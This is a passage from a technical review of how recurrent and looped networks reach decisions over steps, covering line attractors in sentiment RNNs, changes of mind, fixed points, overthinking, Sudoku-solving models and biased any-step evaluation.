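That is plausible, but a late switch could also come from a network that is slow to process input it has already received. Stopping the pen just before the switch and letting the network keep running would help distinguish these explanations. Checking the training digits that begin with similar strokes would also help. If most of them are 5s, 5 was the best available answer at that point.

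The order of the strokes is also partly artificial. De Jong started from ordinary images of digits, thinned each one to a skeleton and had a program compute a path through all the points. A different path through the same 0 would change which part of the digit the network receives first and could change the trace.

### Fixed points in a sentiment classifier

A more thorough approach is to work out what the network does with each word. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks to classify reviews as positive or negative, using four network designs and three datasets. Their main example is an LSTM, a gated recurrent network, trained on Yelp reviews. It classified 95.05% of the test reviews correctly.

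The activity of the trained network's individual units looks chaotic, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in its states across 1,000 reviews. The states of an untrained network were spread over many more directions.

For the blank-input control, they then started the network from states it had visited while reading, let it run without words, and measured how far its state moved at each step relative to the length of the state vector. This movement was often small from the start and fell almost to zero within a few steps, so the network spends most of its time near fixed points.

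To locate these points, the researchers searched for states that a blank step leaves almost unchanged, by minimising

q(h) = ‖h − F(h, 0)‖² / N

where N is the number of units. They started the search from many visited states and kept the results with q below 10⁻⁸. This gave about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve ran in roughly the direction that the output layer reads, so one end corresponds to a firmly negative classification and the other to a firmly positive one.

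Such a curve is called a line attractor. A state pushed off the line returns to it, but a state pushed along the line stays at its new position, because that is also a fixed point. The state of a network with only two fixed points, one for each class, would drift to one of them between words and no longer record how positive the review had been so far.

### What a single word does

Near a fixed point h*, a linear formula approximates the update. With Δh for the distance of the state from h*,

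Δh(t) ≈ J_rec Δh(t−1) + J_inp x(t)

The matrix J_rec describes how a small change in the state carries over to the next step, and J_inp describes how a word changes the state. After k further steps, the effect of the word is J_recᵏ J_inp x.

Any change in the state can be written as a sum of modes, which are patterns that J_rec multiplies by a fixed number λ at each step. The effect of the word k steps later is then

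Σₐ λₐᵏ rₐ (ℓₐ · J_inp x)

Here ℓₐ measures how much of the word's effect on the state goes into mode a, and rₐ is the direction in which that mode moves the state. A mode shrinks to 37% of its size in τ = 1/|ln|λ|| steps, which is about 1.4 words when λ is 0.5 and about 1,000 words when λ is 0.999.

In the Yelp network, almost all modes fade quickly. The slowest has a τ of about 1,000 words, and the next two have a τ of about 100. At the end of an average review, which has about 175 words, the slowest mode still holds 84% of what the first word put into it, while a mode with a τ of 100 holds 17%.

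Maheswaranathan and colleagues measured how strongly individual words push the slowest mode. At fixed points all along the line, positive words such as "amazing" pushed it one way, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words had little effect. The direction r of this mode also matched the direction of the line, so each push moved the state towards a neighbouring fixed point, where it stayed.

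Over a single step, the linear formula missed the true next state by about 10% of the state's length. That may be less impressive than it sounds, because the state often changes little in one step, and a formula that predicted no change might also have a small error. Comparing the two would show how much the linear model adds. Over many steps the errors accumulate, and the linear version classifies whole reviews much worse than the network. However, a linear model trained directly on the task is only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The researchers conclude that the linear version fails because its errors build up rather than because the task needs more than a linear model.

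The analysis therefore describes well how words move the state, but it cannot replace the network. The same arrangement appeared in nearly all the designs and datasets. One exception, a simple ungated network trained on Yelp, had an unstable oscillation.

### The trace as a running total

If the slowest mode barely fades, the score after T words is approximately

s(T) ≈ s(0) + v(x₁) + v(x₂) + … + v(x_T)

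where v(x) is the lasting effect of word x on the score. The trace is a running total of these effects, and the stop-now answer is its sign. In such a network, the decision time is the last word at which the total crosses zero. Putting all the praise at the beginning of a review instead of the end would change the decision time a great deal and the final answer hardly at all. A late switch therefore reflects where the evidence lies in the text, and is no sign that the network found the review difficult.

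With two classes, the score is the logarithm of the odds that the review is positive. Adding scores correctly combines the evidence if each word is independent, so growing confidence is better justified here than in the Continuous Thought Machine, which rereads the same features. But words in a review are not independent. If a writer calls a film "great" five times, a pure running total counts all five, even though they are not five separate reasons to think the review is positive.

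This also suggests why an output layer trained only on finished reviews can work on unfinished ones. Reviews vary in length, so the layer is trained on final states after 50 words as well as after 300. Horoi and colleagues' digits always ended after 28 rows, so their output layer was never trained on earlier states.

With more than two classes, one number is not enough to track the classification. *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs* (2020) found that networks sorting texts into N classes keep their totals on a surface of N − 1 dimensions. For three topics, the surface is a triangle with a corner for each topic. N − 1 dimensions are enough because only the differences between scores matter. If the classes are ordered, as with star ratings, the surface has two dimensions, one for how positive the text is and one for how intense. If a text can have several labels at once,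 the network keeps a separate total for each label.

### Negation and emphasis

A model that only adds up word weights would count "not bad" as negative. Randomly reordering the words tests whether a network does more than add. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found that reordering lowered the accuracy of a gated network trained on Yelp by about 4%, which left it close to that of the additive model.

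They first studied a toy language in which "extremely" doubles the value of the next word and "not" reverses the next four. After training, both words pushed the state sideways off the line, where the network responded differently to the next word. For example, "good" after "not" moved the state in the negative direction. The state returned to the line after one step for "extremely" and four for "not".

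In the network trained on real reviews, the researchers looked for words that changed its response to later words. These included "not", "never" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", which matter before "stars". Two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation in where these words pushed the state. The effects faded with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. When the researchers removed these directions from the state at every step, the network could no longer handle phrases containing these words but still added up positive and negative words.

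A trace shows little of this. The score may hardly move at "not", because the sideways push is at right angles to the line, which runs roughly in the direction the output layer reads. The network's state has already changed in a way that will reverse the effect of the next word, but the change appears in the trace one word late, at "bad".

A word's effect also depends on its position in the review. The network's starting state lies off the line and works like "extremely", so it amplifies the first words. The last words also count for more, because each word has a strong initial effect on the score that settles to a lower value over about 50 words, much as in the invented example. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added 50 blank tokens to the end of every review to let these effects fade. Test accuracy fell by 0.05%, a net loss of 20 reviews. More than 20 answers could depend on the extra weight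 of the last words, since some reviews may have changed from wrong to right and offset others that changed from right to wrong. The most recent words get the same extra weight at every earlier step, so the trace exaggerates their effect throughout.

To check their account, the researchers built a simple model that adds up word weights and lets modifying words and position temporarily change those weights. Its accuracy on Yelp was 95.63%, compared with 93.57% for plain word weights and 95.84% for the recurrent network. Recovering about 90% of the difference is good evidence that these effects explain most of the network's advantage, although two models with equal accuracy can still disagree on individual reviews.

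### Showing the trace to people

Several tools colour each word by the answer the network would give if the input ended there. *Visual analytics tool for the interpretation of hidden states* (2021) calls this the expected prediction and shows it with a heat map of all the class probabilities. It also plots how much the hidden state changes at each word. In one film review, the prediction jumps to strongly positive at an actress's name, which exposes a bias in the network. Another review is negative but ends by praising a different film, and the praise shifts the prediction towards positive. In one trace for a news article, with five possible classes, no class clearly leads until step 15, and the trace hardly changes after step 20.

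The plot of distances could reveal words like "not", which move the state a long way without changing the prediction much. It also corrects for distortion in the tool's two-dimensional map of the states, where a longer line sometimes represents a smaller movement. The paper demonstrates the tool on selected examples and does not test whether it helps users.

Wang and colleagues compared their tool, DeepSeer, with LIME's word-importance scores. They gave each tool to 14 graduate students. Each student spent 30 minutes exploring a network that classified either questions or news stories, then 10 minutes explaining five of its errors.

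| Measure | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights into the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
| Words correctly blamed for errors, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| Mental demand, median on a 7-point scale | 5 | 4 |

Both groups took about the same time. Some DeepSeer users described errors that unfold over several words, which LIME cannot show. One noticed that the model classified a story as sports at the word "football", then switched to world news at "UK" and stayed there.

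All 14 DeepSeer users rated the word-by-word predictions as useful, but the researchers did not test that display on its own. They also did not compare DeepSeer with other tools for recurrent networks, because they could not get two older ones to run. The scoring may also have favoured DeepSeer, because two of the researchers decided the "true" cause of each error by inspecting the network's states and training data, and DeepSeer displays a summary of those states. Nobody retrained a network to see whether the suggested repairs worked.

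DeepSeer's example of the insulting comment shows how easily a trace can lead to a hasty diagnosis. The paper's fictional developer blames "quarters" for the switch to positive because the word appears in 27 positive training sentences and only 1 negative one. But about 92% of all the training sentences are positive, so a word with no connection to either class would appear in about 26 positive sentences and 2 negative ones. The counts are therefore very little evidence that "quarters" caused the switch. The developer's other idea, that the network quickly forgets insults, could explain the switch on its own. Replacing "quarters" with a blank would test whether the word is responsible. If the prediction still turned positive, the word would not be the cause.

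### When a switch counts as a change of mind

In psychology and neuroscience, a change of mind means leaning towards one option and then choosing another. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of mind in artificial networks. Their networks, called agents, learn from rewards to judge whether a cloud of dots is moving left or right. Only some of the dots move together, and the rest jump at random. At each step the agent can answer "left" or "right" or wait for more evidence.

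The recurrent agents were correct 93.3% of the time on average. The researchers calculated that an observer relying on a single step of motion would be correct at most 80.3% of the time. Agents without recurrent connections also exceeded that figure, apparently by waiting for one unusually clear moment, and like the recurrent agents they were faster and more accurate on easy trials than on hard ones. Response times and accuracy therefore cannot show that a network adds up evidence, so the researchers examined the agents' internal states. In the recurrent agents, activity in about 73% of the recurrent units built up faster when the motion was stronger.

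To obtain a trace, they fitted a linear decoder to the agent's states at the moment of response. The decoder predicts the agent's choice, not the true direction of the dots. Its output is the decision variable

DV = ln [P(right) / P(left)]

so positive values favour right. The researchers then applied the same decoder to all the earlier steps. This assumes that a lean towards the right looks the same early in a trial as it does at the response, and one sign of trouble is that the decision variable averaged 2.2 when the dots first appeared. The agent had no evidence yet, but the decoder already favoured right.

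If every change of sign counted, a typical trial that ended with "left" would therefore contain a change of mind. Random fluctuations would add more changes of mind, since a running total of weak evidence can cross zero many times. Wispinski and colleagues used a stricter rule. They moved the boundary from 0 to 2.2 and counted a change of mind only if the variable stayed at least 10 units beyond it, on the side the agent did not choose, for at least four steps in a row.

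Four invented trials, all ending with "left", show how much the rule matters.

| Decision variable, step by step | Above 0 | Above 2.2 | Above 12.2 | Above 12.2 for four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, −5, −12, −20, −30 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2, 6, −4, −11, −20, −30 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 2, 14, 3, −8, −20, −30 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 2, 13, 15, 16, 14, −20 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
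| **Changes of mind** | **4** | **3** | **2** | **1** |

The number of changes of mind therefore depends partly on the definition. Wispinski and colleagues report that most other settings gave qualitatively similar results, which supports the patterns they found but not any particular count.

The decoded agent runs three steps for every new video frame, so four steps in a row always include at least two different frames. A lean that disappears as soon as the next frame arrives therefore cannot meet the four-step requirement. The repeated frames also provide a control. If the decision variable changes between two steps with the same frame, the change must come from further processing.

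Changes of mind were more common when the motion was weak, and more of them corrected an error than introduced one. Both patterns would be expected from almost any system that accumulates noisy evidence. Weak evidence keeps the total near the boundary for longer. Corrections outnumber new errors whenever the final answer is more accurate than the leading answer at an earlier step, because the share of trials that go from wrong to right, minus the share that go from right to wrong, equals the rise in accuracy. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, corrections must exceed new errors by 10 percentage points. The stricter rule leaves out many small switches, so this equation no longer holds exactly, but an excess of corrections is still unsurprising when accuracy improves with time.

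### Decoding decisions in monkeys

Wispinski and colleagues modelled their method on experiments with animals. In *Decoding and perturbing decision states in real time*, Peixoto, Verhein and colleagues (2021) decoded a decision variable from monkeys' neural activity and found large fluctuations from moment to moment within single trials. According to the Simons Foundation's *A Step Toward Mind Reading* (2018), which describes the same experiments, the decoder used only 50 milliseconds of activity from 100 to 200 neurons. Its estimate of how likely the monkey was to make a given choice was off by less than 2% on average.

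The monkeys' changes of mind showed the same two patterns as the agents'. The monkey experiment also tested whether the switches were real or just decoding noise. The computer stopped the dots as soon as the decision variable switched sides, which happened in 5 to 10% of trials, and the value after the switch predicted the monkey's choice well. If the switches had been noise, the monkeys should often have chosen the side the variable favoured before the switch. Wispinski and colleagues identified changes of mind from completed trials, so more of those changes could be noise.

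The test would need some adjustment for the agents, which learned not to respond after the dots disappear. One could instead compare the decoder with the agent's own output layer, which gives probabilities for "left" and "right" at every step. A second set of agents answers by moving a simulated arm towards a target, so their choices can be checked without a decoder. Some of them changed direction on the way, as people did in the same task. These changes corrected more errors than they introduced, though the evidence for this was clear in the 13 people and only marginal in the 10 agents (p = 0.048).

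Other animal studies have used different decoders and rules. *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex* (2015) trained its decoder on trials with only one viable target and applied it to free choices, so the decoder was not fitted to the decisions it was meant to reveal. *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields* (2022) identified changes of mind using a model of the rat's behaviour. It smoothed the model's estimate over 100 milliseconds and ignored changes that reversed at once or fell within 200 milliseconds of the start or end of a trial. Rates of changes of mind are not comparable between studies with such different rules.

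In animals too, the course of a decision depends on more than the incoming evidence. *Initial conditions combine with sensory evidence to induce decision-related dynamics* (2023) reports recordings from monkeys' premotor cortex. Activity before the stimulus appeared predicted how neural activity would develop afterwards, and it varied with how quickly the monkey responded but not with which option it chose.

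## Why a settled answer need not be right, or final

When the input stays fixed, the trace of a recurrent network often flattens out, usually because the state has come close to a fixed point. But the network can settle on a wrong class as firmly as on the right one, and running it for more steps can change a right answer to a wrong one.

### Attraction and contraction

For an input x, a fixed point h* satisfies h* = F(h*, x). In the Continuous Thought Machine, it moves during the run.

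Whether a run ends at h* depends on how the update changes nearby states. Close to h*, the update is approximately linear, as in the sentiment classifier, with the Jacobian J in place of J_rec. If every mode's λ has an absolute value below 1, the fixed point is locally attracting, meaning that runs that come close enough approach it, while others may end elsewhere. If some λ has an absolute value above 1, small deviations in that mode grow. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) points out that a run will then almost never settle there.

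A stronger condition covers all states. The update is a contraction if, for any two states g and h,

‖F(g, x) − F(h, x)‖ ≤ L ‖g − h‖, with L < 1

By Banach's fixed-point theorem, there is then exactly one fixed point for each input. Every run approaches it, and

‖h(t) − h*‖ ≤ Lᵗ ‖h(0) − h*‖

The two-number network from the start of the report is a contraction with L = 0.5. Its run from (4, 0) begins at a distance of 4.12 from the fixed point (0.4, 2), and after four steps the distance is 4.12 / 16 = 0.26.

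In practice nobody knows h* in advance, but a related bound uses the length of the latest step:

‖h(t) − h*‖ ≤ L / (1 − L) × ‖h(t) − h(t−1)‖

With L = 0.5, the distance from the state to the fixed point is at most the length of the last step. With L = 0.99, it can be 99 times that length. Small steps are therefore good evidence of a nearby fixed point only if the network contracts quickly, and a trained network may not be a contraction.

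### Two opposite traces with the same ending

The table compares the earlier run from (4, 0) with a run of the same network on the same input from (0, 4).

| Step | State in the run from (0, 4) | Probability of B, from (0, 4) | Probability of B, from (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 4) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 1 | (0.2, 3) | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| 2 | (0.3, 2.5) | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 3 | (0.35, 2.25) | 0.87 | 0.71 |
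| 4 | (0.375, 2.125) | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Limit | (0.4, 2) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the new run, B leads throughout and steadily loses probability. The input contributes the same (0.2, 1) at every step of both runs, and the traces differ only because the runs started from different points. Someone who saw only the new trace might think that evidence against B was accumulating, while the other trace might suggest that the network was correcting a mistake and becoming more certain of B.

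*Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls a network path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same fixed point or repeating cycle from any starting state. The paper contrasts two updates. With x(t+1) = x(t) + 1, the result depends on the starting value and the number of steps. With x(t+1) = (x(t) + 1) / 2, every run approaches 1.

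Path independence is measured by running the network on each input until it settles, then running it again on the same input from the end state it reached on a different input. The score is the cosine similarity between the two end states, averaged over inputs. A score of 1 means that the starting state made no difference to the direction of the end state.

Anil and colleagues ran networks for many more steps than in training and found that, in a range of tasks, those with higher path-independence scores were more accurate. Training from random starting states, or for a random number of steps, improved accuracy on harder problems, while penalising path independence reduced it. These results make it plausible that path independence improves accuracy. However, varying the number of steps also trains the network to give the right output at more steps, which could improve accuracy by itself.

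The result of a path-independent network doesn't depend on the route it takes, which is why resetting the two-number network to (4, 0) at step 2 didn't change its final answer, but this doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct.

### Running past the training length

If the input only sets the starting state, a path-independent network's settled answer cannot depend on it. Without the contribution (0.2, 1), every run of the two-number network would approach (0, 0), where both classes have a probability of 0.5. A network that receives its input only as the starting state needs several fixed points, so that the input can determine which one the run reaches.

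Labovich proves that, under mild assumptions and for almost all settings of the weights, the fixed points of such a network are isolated. The network can then settle only into one of a fixed set of end states. That is enough for a classifier, and Pacifico and colleagues' networks had one target point per class. But it severely limits a network that solves mazes, because different mazes need different paths. Training the network to reach the right end state is also hard, because the starting state's effect on the end state shrinks exponentially near an attracting fixed point, and the training signal shrinks with it.

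In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks to classify each pixel of a maze as on or off the shortest path. The training mazes were 9 by 9 cells and the test mazes were 13 by 13. Networks trained with 20 steps solved about half of the larger mazes in 20 steps and more than 70% with five extra steps.

They also trained networks on prefix sums. The input is a string of bits, and for each position the network must decide whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In an example trace, the early positions settled first and the last ones settled only at the final step, much as a simple program would work through the string.

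Schwarzschild and colleagues took each answer from the step where the network was most confident, a method that can hide a later decline. Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, ran such networks for many more steps and found that accuracy could collapse as the extra steps turned right answers into wrong ones. They called this *overthinking*.

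Their main remedy, called recall, feeds the original problem back in at every step. They also changed the training so that the network first runs for a random number of steps, then learns to reach the solution from that state in a random number of further steps. This discourages behaviour that works only at a particular step, such as step 5.

After training on 32-bit strings, networks with both changes solved more than 97% of the 512-bit test strings, while networks with neither solved none. On 59 by 59 mazes, accuracy was 83% with recall alone and 97% with both changes, and networks without recall failed. Recall was enough to prevent overthinking on moderately larger strings and mazes, but on chess puzzles accuracy fell after about 70 steps unless the networks had both changes.

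Bansal and colleagues then disturbed networks that had solved a maze. After 50 steps, they replaced the network's state with one from a different maze but kept supplying the original picture. Networks with recall returned to the solution of the original maze. They also recovered when the researchers set the whole state to zero. A network without recall cannot do this, because the state is its only record of the problem.

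A network can overthink even when it has recall and its state seems to have settled. In *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained networks on small photographs for 30 steps and tested them on corrupted photographs for up to 100 steps. One of them, the Conv-GRU, is a gated network that receives the initial image features again at every step. Its accuracy on heavily corrupted photographs fell as it ran longer. After more than 20 steps, its state barely changed from one step to the next, but its loss kept growing.

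A state that truly converged could not produce a loss that grows without limit, because the output layer would receive almost the same numbers every time. More likely, the steps became too small to see on the graph but still added up. If step t has a length of 1/t, for example, step 100 is only 0.01 long, but the lengths of steps 21 to 100 total 1.6. If these steps all point the same way, they can carry the state across a class border. Tran and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the network without one of its gates, in which both the movement and the loss settled.

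### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a recurrent network for puzzles such as Sudoku. Solving a Sudoku amounts to 81 classifications with nine possible digits each, and the puzzle's rules make them depend on one another. An HRM with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 puzzles, solved 55% of the test puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus.

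Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, describes its design. The HRM has two states, z_L and z_H, and two small transformers that update them:

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_L + z_H)

The network updates z_L twice, then z_H once. It does this twice in each step, and then the output layer computes an answer from z_H. Both states carry over to the next step, and the network runs for 16 steps at test time. "Hierarchical" refers to the two rates of updating.

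The HRM uses per-step training, but the gradient passes through only the last update of each state. The HRM's developers justify this shortcut by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point. At a fixed point z*, the exact effect of the weights θ is

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ

where I is the identity matrix and J is the Jacobian of F. The HRM replaces (I − J)⁻¹ with I. In the two-number network, J is 0.5 times the identity, so (I − J)⁻¹ is 2I. The shortcut would halve the gradient but leave its direction unchanged. With a less uniform J, the direction changes too.

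Jolicoeur-Martineau doubts that the HRM reaches a fixed point before training applies the shortcut, since it has made only four updates by then. Even in an example from the HRM's developers with much longer cycles, z_H was still clearly changing at every step. Jolicoeur-Martineau's network, the Tiny Recursion Model, doesn't need to reach a fixed point because its training passes the gradient through a full cycle of updates. It solved 87.4% of the Sudoku-Extreme test puzzles, but only 56.5% when trained with the HRM's shortcut.

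### False fixed points in Sudoku

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, examined how the trained HRM's state changes from one full step to the next and found that it often settles over many steps. This finding is compatible with Jolicoeur-Martineau's objection, which concerns the few updates within a step during training.

On a single puzzle, the loss typically drops to a plateau and stays there for many steps before falling suddenly to zero, if it ever does. Averaged over all test puzzles, the loss falls smoothly from step to step, which looks like gradual refinement, but sudden solutions can easily produce a smooth average. If every unsolved puzzle had a 10% chance of being solved at each step, the share solved would be 10%, 19% and 27% after the first three steps and 81% after 16, even though no puzzle was ever partly solved.

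Ren and Liu drew the path of the state on a plane showing the two directions in which it varies most, and distinguished four patterns:

- The network finds the solution within a few steps.
- The state lingers near one point for many steps, then jumps to the solution.
- The state wanders or oscillates without finding a solution.
- The state settles at a point whose output is wrong.

They sorted the runs by eye, and a state that looks still on such a plane could be moving in other directions. A further test gives firmer evidence that wrong answers can attract the state. They took a puzzle that the network had solved after a long delay and started the network from many states around the false point and the true one. It reached the solution in one or two steps from states nearer the true point, but stayed trapped for many steps or for the whole run from states nearer the false point.

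To find out what makes a false point attractive, Ren and Liu counted how many extra times a digit appeared in each row, column and box. In their example, the count was lower at the false point than just around it, so the false answer was better by this measure than the answers closest to it. Between the false point and the true solution, the count rose slightly before falling to zero. They caution that this does not prove the network is minimising the count.

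In Sudoku, you can detect a settled but wrong answer by looking for repeated digits. When a classifier settles on "dog" for a picture of a cat, there is no similar rule to check, so you can't detect the mistake from its unchanging outputs.

The HRM also made the opposite error, changing correct answers to wrong ones. On puzzles with only one row or one cell missing, it kept the solution only about 75% of the time. Sometimes it filled the row correctly in the first two steps and then made it wrong, and it could get a puzzle with one empty cell wrong at every step. Ren and Liu attribute these failures to the training set, which contained only very hard puzzles. Adding easier copies, with some of the blanks filled in, fixed the failures and raised accuracy on the hard puzzles from 55.0% to 59.9%.

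They describe the network as guessing, because it accepts the first fixed point it reaches. If so, more attempts should help, so they gave the network nine versions of each puzzle with the digits renamed, or ran ten versions of the network saved at different points in training. They took a majority vote among the runs that the network's own stopping rule had ended.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
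| Original network, one attempt | 55.0% |
| Ten saved versions of the network | 64.2% |
| Renamed digits | 73.2% |
| Saved versions and renamed digits | 85.4% |
| Both, with easier puzzles added to training | 96.9% |

"Guessing" fairly describes which fixed point the network reaches, but not how it fills the cells. Fifty empty cells can hold about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations of digits, so random filling would almost certainly fail. Many sound search methods also benefit from several starting points, and sudden success is natural in Sudoku because one correct digit can force many others. The answers do not visibly improve during the plateau, but it takes interventions to find out whether those steps contribute something that the output layer doesn't show.

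*Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) describes Attractor Models, in which one transformer proposes an answer and a second refines it until the relative change falls below a set tolerance. The resulting fixed point is the model's answer. A model with 27 million parameters solved 91.4% of Sudoku-Extreme. During training, the proposals moved closer to the fixed point and needed fewer refinement steps, until the models worked almost as well without any refinement. A short, flat trace can therefore mean that the network had nearly reached its final answer before the first recorded step. The stopping rule measures only how much the answer changes, so it does not distinguish a true fixed point from a false one.

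### Why late steps look alike

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, prove that two common tests of a looped transformer, skipping one of its steps and comparing the states at successive steps, are uninformative once the state has settled. If skipping makes no difference and the states are similar, the network might seem to refine its answer gradually, but after the state has settled, these results can't distinguish gradual refinement from a procedure with distinct stages.

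At a fixed point, another step returns the same state, so skipping it changes nothing, however the network got there. In the two-number example, step 10 moves the state by less than 0.01 in both runs, and skipping it would not change either answer, even though the classification reversed earlier in one run and never changed in the other. Near a fixed point, if the update is a contraction and no late step is longer than ε, skipping k steps changes the final state by at most kε.

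Zhang and colleagues trained 64 looped transformers until they were perfect on inputs of the training length. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, so they must have learned different procedures. Fifty of them solved enough longer inputs for the skipping test, and skipping a single step never made any of these fail an example it had otherwise solved. The similarity between steps was also a poor predictor of accuracy on longer inputs, with correlations no stronger than 0.32.

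The researchers propose measuring each output position's decision time separately. If the latest decision time grows in proportion to the length of the input, the network is probably working through the input in order. If it grows with the logarithm of the length, the network may be combining pieces in parallel. If it stays constant, the network is using a shortcut.

They applied this measure to tasks in which each position depends on everything before it. In one task, each input symbol is a way of rearranging four objects, and the network must give the combined rearrangement so far, which is one of 24 classes. The networks solved a roughly constant number of positions per step, from left to right. Their speed closely matched the minimum that training required. For example, a network trained to handle 32 positions in 32 steps solved one per step.

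Such a network needs enough steps to reach the end of the input, but further steps can lower its accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy per position on inputs of 32 symbols.

| Task | Steps in training at this length | 8 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 48 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranging four objects | about 8 | 69% | 97% | 85% | 78% |
| Adding numbers modulo 60 | about 8 | 75% | 74% | 12% | 5% |
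| Rearranging five objects | 32 | 26% | 51% | 99% | not given |

The networks in the first row solve about two positions per step, so they should need 16 steps for 32 positions, and their accuracy is highest at 16 steps. Zhang and colleagues suggest using this calculation to choose when to stop. It is based on how far the computation has progressed, not on whether the state has stopped moving.

They also tested Anil and colleagues' path-independence score on three groups of 16 networks. Its rank correlations with accuracy on longer inputs were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21. The correlations were higher, at 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58, for a simpler measure: how much of a training-length input the network finished within its allotted steps. Because the tasks and architectures differ from those of the 2022 experiments, these results limit the earlier finding but don't refute it.

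### Reaching an answer and holding it

A falling accuracy curve does not show whether a network failed to find the answer or found it and then lost it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse in Looped Transformers*, distinguished these cases using a task in which they knew every intermediate answer. The network receives the rules and starting condition of a small machine, along with a series of 32 symbols. For each symbol, it must give the machine's new condition and output. In the main models, the answer for symbol k first becomes correct at step k.

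Models trained only on their last answer, at step 32, were 100% correct at that step. Accuracy fell to 60.8% one step later and to 22.3% by step 64, although the input had not changed. The loss applied only at step 32, so training did not directly penalize the models for changing their answers afterward.

A small change to the training made the answers last. For each example, the researchers still applied the loss at step 32, but to the answer for one randomly chosen symbol. If they chose the fifth symbol, its answer had to remain readable 27 steps after it first appeared. Models trained this way kept 99.8% of their final answers at step 64, although they had no more labels per example than the original models.

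Varying the number of steps also helped. Models that always ran four steps beyond the length of the input were 30.0% correct at step 64, while models whose extra steps varied between zero and eight, with the same average, were 85.6% correct. Zhou and colleagues also adapted Bansal and colleagues' training method, which blocks gradients from reaching the first part of a run. Only one of three models trained this way learned the task. With the same random stopping points but no blocking, all three learned it and kept 97.9% of their answers at step 64. The random stopping points may therefore account for much of the method's success, though Bansal and colleagues used a different architecture and different tasks.

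Even when the answer for a symbol stays correct, the rest of the network may still depend on further changes to that symbol's state. Zhou and colleagues froze the state at each position as soon as its answer became correct. In the models trained on randomly chosen symbols, accuracy on the last answer fell from 100% to 4.1%. Freezing each state two steps later restored accuracy to 99.8%. When they instead stored the answers elsewhere and let the states keep changing, every answer stayed correct.

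The same happened in a maze network that Bansal and colleagues had released. It solved all 32 test mazes at every step from 25 to 120, so it did not overthink. But when the researchers froze each pixel's state at its decision time, the network solved none. Freezing two steps later gave 28 solved mazes, and four steps later all 32. The computation is therefore not finished at the decision time. A pixel's answer may be final while its neighbours still depend on further changes in its state.

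### Counting an answer that is right at some step

When right answers appear and disappear, it is tempting to count a question as solved if the network was right at any step. This inflates the result. If each of n answers is independently right with probability p, the chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Random guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. With a new guess at each step, the chance of at least one right guess is 1 − 0.75⁴ = 68% over four steps and 94% over ten. This increase involves no learning. It comes from using the answer key to choose the step, and no key is available when the network is given a new question.

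*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) gives a real example. Aviss modified a 27-billion-parameter language model so that each layer passes a state from one token to the next. The model can also make several passes before it produces each token. Aviss tested it on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard questions with four options each.

| Passes per token | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
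| 1 | 55.1% |
| 2 | 47.0% |
| 3 | 47.5% |
| 4 | 42.9% |
| The number that works for each question, from 1 to 4 | 61.1% |
| Comparison model without the new state, one pass | 46.0% |

The paper mainly compares accuracies of 61.1% and 46.0%. Aviss got the higher figure by trying one pass first and using more only if the answer was wrong. With any fixed number of passes above one, the model did worse than with a single pass. With four passes, it got 36 of the 109 questions it had answered correctly with one pass wrong, and it corrected only 12 of the other 89.

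Aviss calls 61.1% a bound on the architecture's capacity, and argues that the method differs from repeated sampling because the model performs a different computation for each number of passes. That difference is real, but it doesn't remove the bias. Four different methods of guessing would also score 68% if the answer key were used to choose which guess counted for each question. A fair comparison would give the other model four attempts as well.

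Aviss's data suggest how large the effect is. The single-pass model ran twice with different batch settings, which changed the rounding of its calculations. It answered 101 of 198 questions correctly in the first run and 109 in the second. Of these, 14 were right only in the first run and 22 only in the second, so at least one run was right on 123 questions, or 62.1%. By that count, two single-pass attempts score slightly higher than the choice among four depths.

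A fair rule for choosing the step must work without the correct class labels. Schwarzschild and colleagues used the network's confidence to choose it. Tran and colleagues rotated each test picture, had the network predict the rotation as well as the class, and stopped at the step where the rotation predictions were most accurate. With this rule, the Conv-GRU averaged 51.5% accuracy on the heavily corrupted photographs. Using the class labels to choose the best step for each type of corruption would have given 52.5%.

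## Language models that reuse their layers

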